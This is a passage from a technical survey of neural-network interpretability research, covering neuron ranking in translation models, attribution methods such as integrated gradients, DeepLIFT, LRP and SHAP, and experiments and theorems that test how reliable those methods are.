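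Removing neuron 988 made no large difference on sentences taken from real text. Lakretz and colleagues found the neuron's role only because they had written sentences that required it.

### Ranking neurons in translation models

Testing one grammatical rule at a time is slow and finds only what the researcher thought to test. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues looked for important neurons without choosing a concept in advance. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. They reasoned that if a property matters for the task, separately trained models should each develop a neuron for it. Their simplest ranking scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another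 model.

They then set neurons to zero while the model translated. Zeroing the top 50 of an English–Spanish model's 500 neurons lowered its BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons had simple descriptions. The word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in one neuron's activation, and the word's identity accounted for 94% in another's.

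Anthony Bau and colleagues also tried to control the translations. They picked the neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense, and set them to values typical of the opposite property, or beyond. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of attempts and present into past in 49%. By changing five neurons for each property, they could switch singular and plural in at most 37% of cases and grammatical gender in 21%. They suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is.

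In a companion study, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) instead ranked neurons by their relevance to a given concept. They recorded every neuron's activation on every word, trained a linear classifier on these activations to predict a label such as the word's part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. A penalty on the weights discouraged the classifier from using unnecessary neurons, but still let it spread weight across groups of similar neurons.

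Dalvi and colleagues' classifier scored 93.5% when it predicted English parts of speech from all of a translation model's neurons. When they kept only the top-ranked tenth of the neurons and set the rest to zero, it scored 69.8%, against 15.8% with the bottom tenth. After retraining, it reached 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom tenth. Even the lowest-ranked neurons therefore contained a great deal of information about parts of speech, which was less concentrated than the first test suggested. Information about the names of months was concentrated in a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs each took several dozen.

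These rankings call for caution for two reasons. First, giving each word its most common part of speech, without looking at the network, is 91.6% accurate, so a classifier could do nearly as well by recognizing individual words. Second, the neurons from which grammar was easiest to read were not the ones that mattered most for translation. When Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from the translation model, following the part-of-speech ranking did less damage than following the ranking by correlation between models.

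### Is the ranking good, or only the classifier?

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) generalized these worries in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers had been using the same classifier both to rank neurons and to test the ranking. High accuracy could therefore mean either that the ranking was good or only that the classifier was good at extracting information from whatever neurons it was given.

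To separate the quality of a neuron ranking from the quality of the classifier that uses it, Antverg and Belinkov paired two classifiers with different rankings, including random and reversed ones. One was the linear classifier that Dalvi and colleagues had used, and the other assumed that activations follow a bell curve. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, counting each of the 768 dimensions of a layer's output as a neuron, and tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own supposedly best ranking. The bell-curve classifier was also better at memorizing which label went with which word, which raised its accuracy without improving its ranking.

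They then tested whether the model used the top-ranked neurons. A successful change had to alter only the property in question, for example turning "makes" into "made" but not into "prepared". Setting neurons to zero was little help, since in most cases about 400 of the 768 in an early layer could be zeroed without affecting the output. Shifting each neuron towards its average for the opposite property worked better. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender produced the intended change in 37% of words, while zeroing them produced it in none.

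The ranking that usually worked best for changing the output used no classifier. It ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between, say, masculine and feminine words. For choosing which neurons to give a classifier, it was usually the worst of the three main rankings. The bell-curve ranking was the best for choosing small groups of neurons, but was usually the worst for changing the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information that can be decoded from neurons overlaps with the information the model uses, but is not the same.

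Their shifts were large, however. The top-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between the two averages, which may take it well outside its normal range. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons can change a word's gender or tense, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them for this.

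## Integrated gradients and how they divide credit among inputs, 2010–2018

While some researchers were labeling single neurons, others were developing attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output.

### Saliency maps

The simplest such score is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability. A positive value means that a small increase in that input would make the class more likely. They tried this on a classifier that used flower measurements to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. According to the explanations, *Iris setosa* was classified as not *versicolor* because its petals were smaller, and *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. A single ranking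 of the measurements for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the use of gradients to large image classifiers. They started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, and the gradient gives the weights. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map.

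Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps highlighted the right part of the image by entering a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They had trained their network only on labels for whole images. They took the most salient pixels, used colour to extend them to the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, well behind the winner's 29.9% but better than the 50.0% they had achieved the year before with a system trained on marked object locations. So the gradients were often large on the object.

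### Where gradients go wrong

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which is not the same as credit for the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x. Gradient times input, another common score, is also zero there.

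Removing inputs one at a time can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, setting either to zero changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, even though setting both to zero reduces the output to zero. Ablations of single neurons have the same redundancy problem.

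The two-word network has a different problem. Its output is F = g − 2·ReLU(g + n − 1), and for "not good" both inputs equal 1. The gradient is −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", so gradient times input gives the same two numbers. They add up to −3, but the output is −1. The missing +2 comes from the neuron's bias, which isn't part of the input, so the scores don't divide the output between the two words, although they describe the slope correctly.

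### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was an early attempt to divide the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score, which they call relevance, and pass it back one layer at a time. Each neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

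share passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. If a neuron has a relevance of 8, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its total, they receive 6 and 2. The relevance in every layer adds up to the output score.

Bach and colleagues pointed out that it is not enough for the pixel scores to add up to the output. A method could do this by giving every pixel a score with the same sign as the output, and then no pixel would ever count as evidence against the answer. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor, so both methods fail on the same examples where the function is flat.

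DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, avoids flat regions by comparing two inputs. The user chooses a reference input, such as an all-black image, and the method records how much each neuron's activation differs between the reference and the real input. It then works backwards as gradients do, but at each nonlinearity it replaces the gradient with a ratio:

(change in the neuron's output) / (change in the neuron's input).

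In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Since x changed by 2, it receives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. The contributions always add up to this change, a property that *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, already required. The calculation takes a single backward pass.

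Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked at Google, rejected both LRP and DeepLIFT because the scores can depend on how a network is built, even when its behaviour is the same. They give two networks as an example:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. Both output 1 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 when both inputs are zero. Yet DeepLIFT's basic rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, and 2 and −1 in network B. The scores differ because ratios of larger changes, unlike gradients, generally don't obey the chain rule, so passing a ratio back through several steps can give a different answer from computing it in one step.

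How serious this is depends on what the scores are for. If they are meant to describe how the output depends on the input, two networks with identical outputs should get identical scores. But someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer might expect the scores to differ, because A and B compute the answer differently.

### The integrated gradients formula

Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so they pass the test that DeepLIFT fails. Their weakness is that they look at a single point. Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages them over a range of inputs between a baseline x′ and the real input x. For input number i, the score is

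IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, this is like slowly turning up the brightness of the photograph. For each individual input, such as a pixel, the integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how far that input moved from its baseline value.

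For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the line runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so it averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. On f, 20 points give a score of 0.9 and 100 points give 0.98 (counting the gradient at the bend as zero). For text, each word is a vector, and its score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

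The user also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. They used a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for each word. No word has the zero vector, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The choice of baseline affects every score, and it later became the most disputed part of the method.

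### Why the scores add up

The IG scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and the proof is short. Suppose we move along the line by increasing α. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). On the right side, each term becomes the score of one input. Therefore

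Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, provided the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path. This is usually but not always true for ReLU networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The function has a bend wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the line from baseline to input, so the gradient is undefined along the whole line and the IG scores are undefined too.

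Additivity is useful in practice for detecting when the calculation has used too few points. It is little help in judging whether the credit went to the right inputs, since the credits would also add up if the top-left pixel received the entire total.

### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

To justify how IG divides the total, Sundararajan and colleagues listed properties that any attribution method should have.

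| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in only one part, and the outputs differ, that part gets a score other than zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. |
| Additivity to the total | The scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero. |
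| Linearity | If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | Two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. |

Plain gradients lack sensitivity, and DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance. Integrated gradients has all six properties. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued, in two steps, that it is the only reasonable choice.

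Path methods accumulate gradients along a path, not necessarily straight, from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and additivity together. They took this result from economics, which uses the same mathematics to divide the cost of a joint project among several parties.

The choice of path affects how we divide credit among the inputs. In the two-word network, if we start with no words and add "good" first, "good" raises the output by 1 and "not" then lowers it by 2. If we add "not" first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the output by 1. Both paths account for the total of −1. The second step was to prove that the straight line is the only path that always respects symmetry. If a path moves one input ahead of another, we can construct a function that treats the two inputs identically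 but for which the path gives them unequal scores.

Both steps turned out to have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the claim about path methods is false as stated. In the economic problem, greater demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises. The claim can be repaired by also requiring that no input gets a negative score if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods use a path on which no input ever moves backwards, or average over such paths.

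The symmetry argument fails because symmetry only restricts cases in which two inputs have matching values, so a method can use straight lines in those cases and other paths elsewhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives an example of such a method, though it describes the example as artificial and finds no reason to abandon straight lines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying each of several other sets of conditions. One set adds the requirement that changing an input's units, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the scores.

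These corrections don't change the formula or its six properties, so they matter little to people who use IG. But a uniqueness theorem is convincing only if its conditions are, and it can't show that the scores will be useful. Researchers still propose other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, replaces the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest route through a curved space.

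### Shapley values

The main alternative to IG, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over several paths. Computing it involves switching the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. With n inputs there are n! orders, and each one corresponds to a path that runs along the edges of a box instead of straight through it, as IG's path does.

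Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

- On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two. The output equals x₁ all the way, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.
- If we switch x₁ first, the output stays at 0, and the later switch of x₂ raises it to 1. In the other order, x₁ gets the credit. The Shapley value is therefore 1/2 for each.

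Shrikumar and colleagues consider the IG answer misleading because it hides that both inputs are necessary. Their second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues think that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. A single score per input can't show both that raising x₁ a little increases the output while raising x₂ does nothing, and that setting either one to zero removes the output.

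The Shapley calculation also takes far more computation than IG. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. Even one sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while IG takes at most a few hundred gradient calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the Shapley calculation runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that are unlike anything in its training data. IG has a milder version of the same problem. A half-bright photograph is fairly ordinary, but a point halfway between zero and a word's vector does not represent a word.

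### LIME and SHAP

Two other popular methods need no gradients, so they work on any kind of model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME deletes random groups of words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores for the words or patches.

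Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. The study had no control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations, but the change is large. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME, like a gradient, may cover only a region around the input where the model's output is flat, and so miss a feature that matters.

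Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected LIME to Shapley values. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all explain an output as a constant plus one number for each input that is present. Within this family, they proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The numbers add up to the output.
- Absent inputs get zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score doesn't fall.

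SHAP computes Shapley values, replacing each missing input with what one would expect from the data. Its Kernel SHAP version uses LIME's procedure but chooses the weights so that the linear model recovers the Shapley values.

IG and SHAP each came with a proof of uniqueness in the same year. They can still disagree, as they do on min(x₁, x₂), because the proofs start from different conditions. SHAP treats each input as either present or absent, while IG also uses the values in between.

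### Integrated gradients for "not good"

The two-word network is an example of IG applied to inputs that interact. If the baseline is no words, the line to "not good" passes through points where g and n both equal α. The neuron is off until α reaches 1/2 and on after that.

| Part of the line | Gradient for "good" | Gradient for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1/2 (neuron off) | 1 | 0 |
| α above 1/2 (neuron on) | −1 | −2 |
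| Average, which is the IG score | 0 | −1 |

The scores add up to −1, the output for "not good". Shapley values are the same here, since they average the two orders worked out earlier. Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Score for "good" | Score for "not" | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good" alone | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "not" alone | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three rows are correct, but each makes a different comparison. The second row compares "not good" with "good", which scores higher and differs only in lacking "not". The third compares "not good" with "not" alone, which also scores higher and differs only in lacking "good".

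The zero for "good" in the first row is the sum of two effects that cancel. The direct route contributes +1. The neuron subtracts 2, and IG assigns −1 to each of the two words because the neuron treats them identically. A word that the network never used would also get zero, so a zero doesn't show that a word had no effect.

Suppose a second network outputs −n, so that "not" always counts as criticism and "good" is irrelevant. For "not good" with no words as the baseline, IG again gives "good" 0 and "not" −1. But the original network scores "good" alone as 1 and "not" alone as 0, while the new one scores them as 0 and −1. We can tell from the description of the hidden neuron, but not from the attributions, whether the network has learned that "not" reverses "good" or only that "not" is bad. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or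 the logic of the network. Later researchers applied IG to the neurons themselves, which recovers some of the missing information.

### Finding the words that models overlook

Attribution scores can show that a model depends on the wrong parts of its input, even though they don't show how inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues found a model that treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

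In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues made the most thorough early use of IG, applying it to three question-answering models. The first answered questions about photographs with 61.1% accuracy. For its baseline, they kept the photograph and emptied the question, so the IG scores measured only the effect of the words.

The model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". But "symmetrical" had a low score, and replacing it with "spherical" did not change the answer. Across many questions, the highest scores often went to general words such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often scored close to zero. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated low-scoring noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of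 the questions it had originally answered correctly.

They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model kept more than half of its accuracy. But it kept 44.3% with no question at all, so many of the answers evidently came from the photograph alone.

Next, they used the scores to design attacks. They put phrases made of high-scoring general words in front of each question. Adding these phrases shouldn't change the answer. For comparison, they tried phrases made of low-scoring words.

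| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| all three attacks combined | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| all three comparison phrases combined | 46.9% |

The comparison phrases make this good evidence for the scores. Any added phrase does some harm, but the high-scoring words do much more. Length doesn't explain the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. However, Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote the phrases by hand and tried only a few.

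The second model answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, such as "take the first row". Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four attack phrases placed before or after the question, and to 27.1% with two comparison phrases. IG also showed that the model sometimes reached the right answer for a bad reason. Asked "which nation earned the most gold medals", it picked the first row, which worked only because the table was sorted by rank. Its accuracy was 23% on a version of the test with rearranged tables.

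Mudrakarta and colleagues used the third model, which answered questions about a paragraph, to test whether the scores could predict which attacks designed by other researchers would succeed. Each attack adds a misleading sentence to the paragraph without changing the correct answer. Of 1,000 attacks, 492 failed. The failure rate was 63% when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% otherwise. The scores therefore had some predictive value, although the attacks lacking such a word may have failed more often just because their sentences resembled the question less.

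Mudrakarta and colleagues used only integrated gradients, because the method was easy to run and justified by axioms. Their experiments show that its scores can expose real weaknesses, but they don't show that plain gradients or deleting one word at a time would have missed those weaknesses.

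## Experiments and theorems that tested attribution methods, 2017–2024

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows an IG map for a photograph that a network correctly labelled "goldfinch". The map highlights the green background. The map may be right, if the network uses greenery to recognize goldfinches. IG may also have highlighted the wrong pixels, or the network may respond strangely to the dimmed copies of the photograph that IG feeds it, which are unlike its training images. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody has an independent record of what the network used.

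People can't tell whether an attribution map is correct just by looking at it, either. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after altering the top left corner of each image so that its brightness indicated the digit. They confirmed that the network relied heavily on the corner by removing it from the test images. The map that correctly highlighted the corner looked wrong, while a map from an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the network, looked sensible because it traced the digit.

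Researchers therefore looked for tests that don't require knowing the right scores. Most of these tests change the network or the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the scores.

### Randomizing the weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from last to first, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

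Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. In the IG map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible even with several blocks of layers randomized. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar, but when the scores kept their signs, the ranking's correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

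The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is its brightness when the baseline is black. If the gradients become noise, the product is a noisy copy of the photograph.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of IG, disputed an earlier version of these results, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in a note. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network, so the rankings agree about most of the image. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying the image by random numbers gives about the same figure (0.424). With signs included, the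 correlation fell to zero. They added that this did not show IG to be trustworthy, and that attribution maps needed more careful design.

This exchange ended with little disagreement about the numbers. Integrated gradients scores do depend on the network's weights, but people often display the scores' absolute values, and the resulting picture can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

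Later replies questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. When an image contains a single digit on a blank background, a correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map may well do the same. They designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both. This was true for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test but passed this one. They didn't test IG.

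Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. First, a method that outputs random scores does extremely well on the test, since two random maps never resemble each other. Second, a good map should stay partly the same when the top layers are randomized, because the early layers are still intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should get low scores both before and after randomization. The researchers also ran their own test, covering high-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the image, and guided backpropagation and LRP clearly outperformed IG. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, but the objection about noise holds whichever method one prefers. The randomization test can detect a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to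 rank the other methods.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test scores is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the network's accuracy falls. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly. But an image with many pixels deleted is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much of the accuracy a network loses when pixels are removed is due to the images looking unfamiliar. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information, so the first network's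 accuracy fell mainly because they looked unfamiliar.

Their solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain), follows these steps:

1. Compute scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.
4. Compare the result with removing random pixels. A useful method should lower accuracy more.

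Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the informative inputs had been removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until all the useless inputs were gone.

On three collections of photographs, IG, plain gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that IG also did poorly in a separate ROAR test on small photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Averaging the scores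 without squaring them didn't help.

IG may have failed partly because of how the test handles signs. Squaring the original scores, without using noisy copies, raised IG slightly above random. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. These pixels count against the predicted class, but a network can still learn from them.

ROAR also has more general problems. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area leaks information. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognize. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), reduces this leak and needs no retraining. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both tests favour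 blurrier maps. This may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

Retraining also changes the network. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of two inputs that carry nearly the same information, where the original network uses only the first. A perfect attribution method would credit only that input. After it is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second input and does just as well, so the method appears to have failed. ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels a network would need to learn the task than which pixels the original network used. IG's poor result is a good reason not to treat its top pixels as essential, but it doesn't show that the scores misdescribe the original network.

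### Shifting the input and changing the baseline

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested attribution methods on two networks that differ only in how they encode their input. Adding a constant vector m to every input need not affect a network, because a change in the first layer's biases can cancel it:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

One network read digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. A second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. The two networks had identical outputs and gradients. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both when the baseline was a black image. When the baseline was a vector of zeros, the scores differed, because zero represented black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's.

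Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the model's biases to cancel it. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for every baseline they tried, although it had no effect on the output. They concluded that methods like IG can be unreliable. But the IG formula uses only the difference between input and baseline and the gradients between them, so adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would have left the scores unchanged. The experiment is better evidence against choosing a baseline by habit than against the formula. It also illustrates the wider risk that someone can deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead people about what it relies on.

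Even with a sensible baseline, IG gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, IG with a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance.

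They compared several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Parts of the image in that colour get no credit |
| The valid image furthest from the original | It contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the noise by chance and get little credit |
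| Many training images, with the scores averaged | The calculation needs more samples |

The last option, called expected gradients, compares the output with the network's average output on the training images. In a test on 1,000 photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues deleted the top-scoring pixels without retraining the network. Baselines of training images and of uniform random noise did better than most. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when deleting a pixel meant blurring it. Both the test and the baseline depend on a definition of what a missing pixel looks like, and methods that share the test's definition may have an advantage.

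Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline, and there may not be one, because each baseline sets up a different comparison. Someone who wants to know why a patient's risk is higher than average, for example, needs a baseline of typical patients rather than zeros.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues give the example of researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in general, scores of this kind cannot support such conclusions.

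Their theorem concerns how the output depends on one input within a small neighbourhood of its current value. It has three main conditions:

- The attribution method has additivity to the total. It must also handle sums separately, so if the output is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score of each input depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood.
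- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Now take any two ways in which the output might respond inside the neighbourhood, such as rising and falling. Suppose a rule decides between them by looking only at the attribution scores. Then

(success rate on rising models) + (success rate on falling models) ≤ 1,

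where each success rate is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee to do better than guessing.

A single input with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1 is enough to show why. Compare these three functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1/2 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
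| Peaked: 4x up to 1/2, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Steep start: 5x − 2 up to 1/2, then x | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |

The steady and peaked functions have the same attribution, yet a small increase from 1 raises the steady function's output and lowers the peaked function's. The steady and steep-start functions behave identically near 1 but have different attributions. With only one input, additivity means the attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. We can therefore give a function any attribution by changing it between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input, while keeping its behaviour near the input the same. The general proof uses the same idea.

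All three attributions correctly measure how much the output changes between the baseline and the input. The mistake is to use them to predict how the output would change if the input changed.

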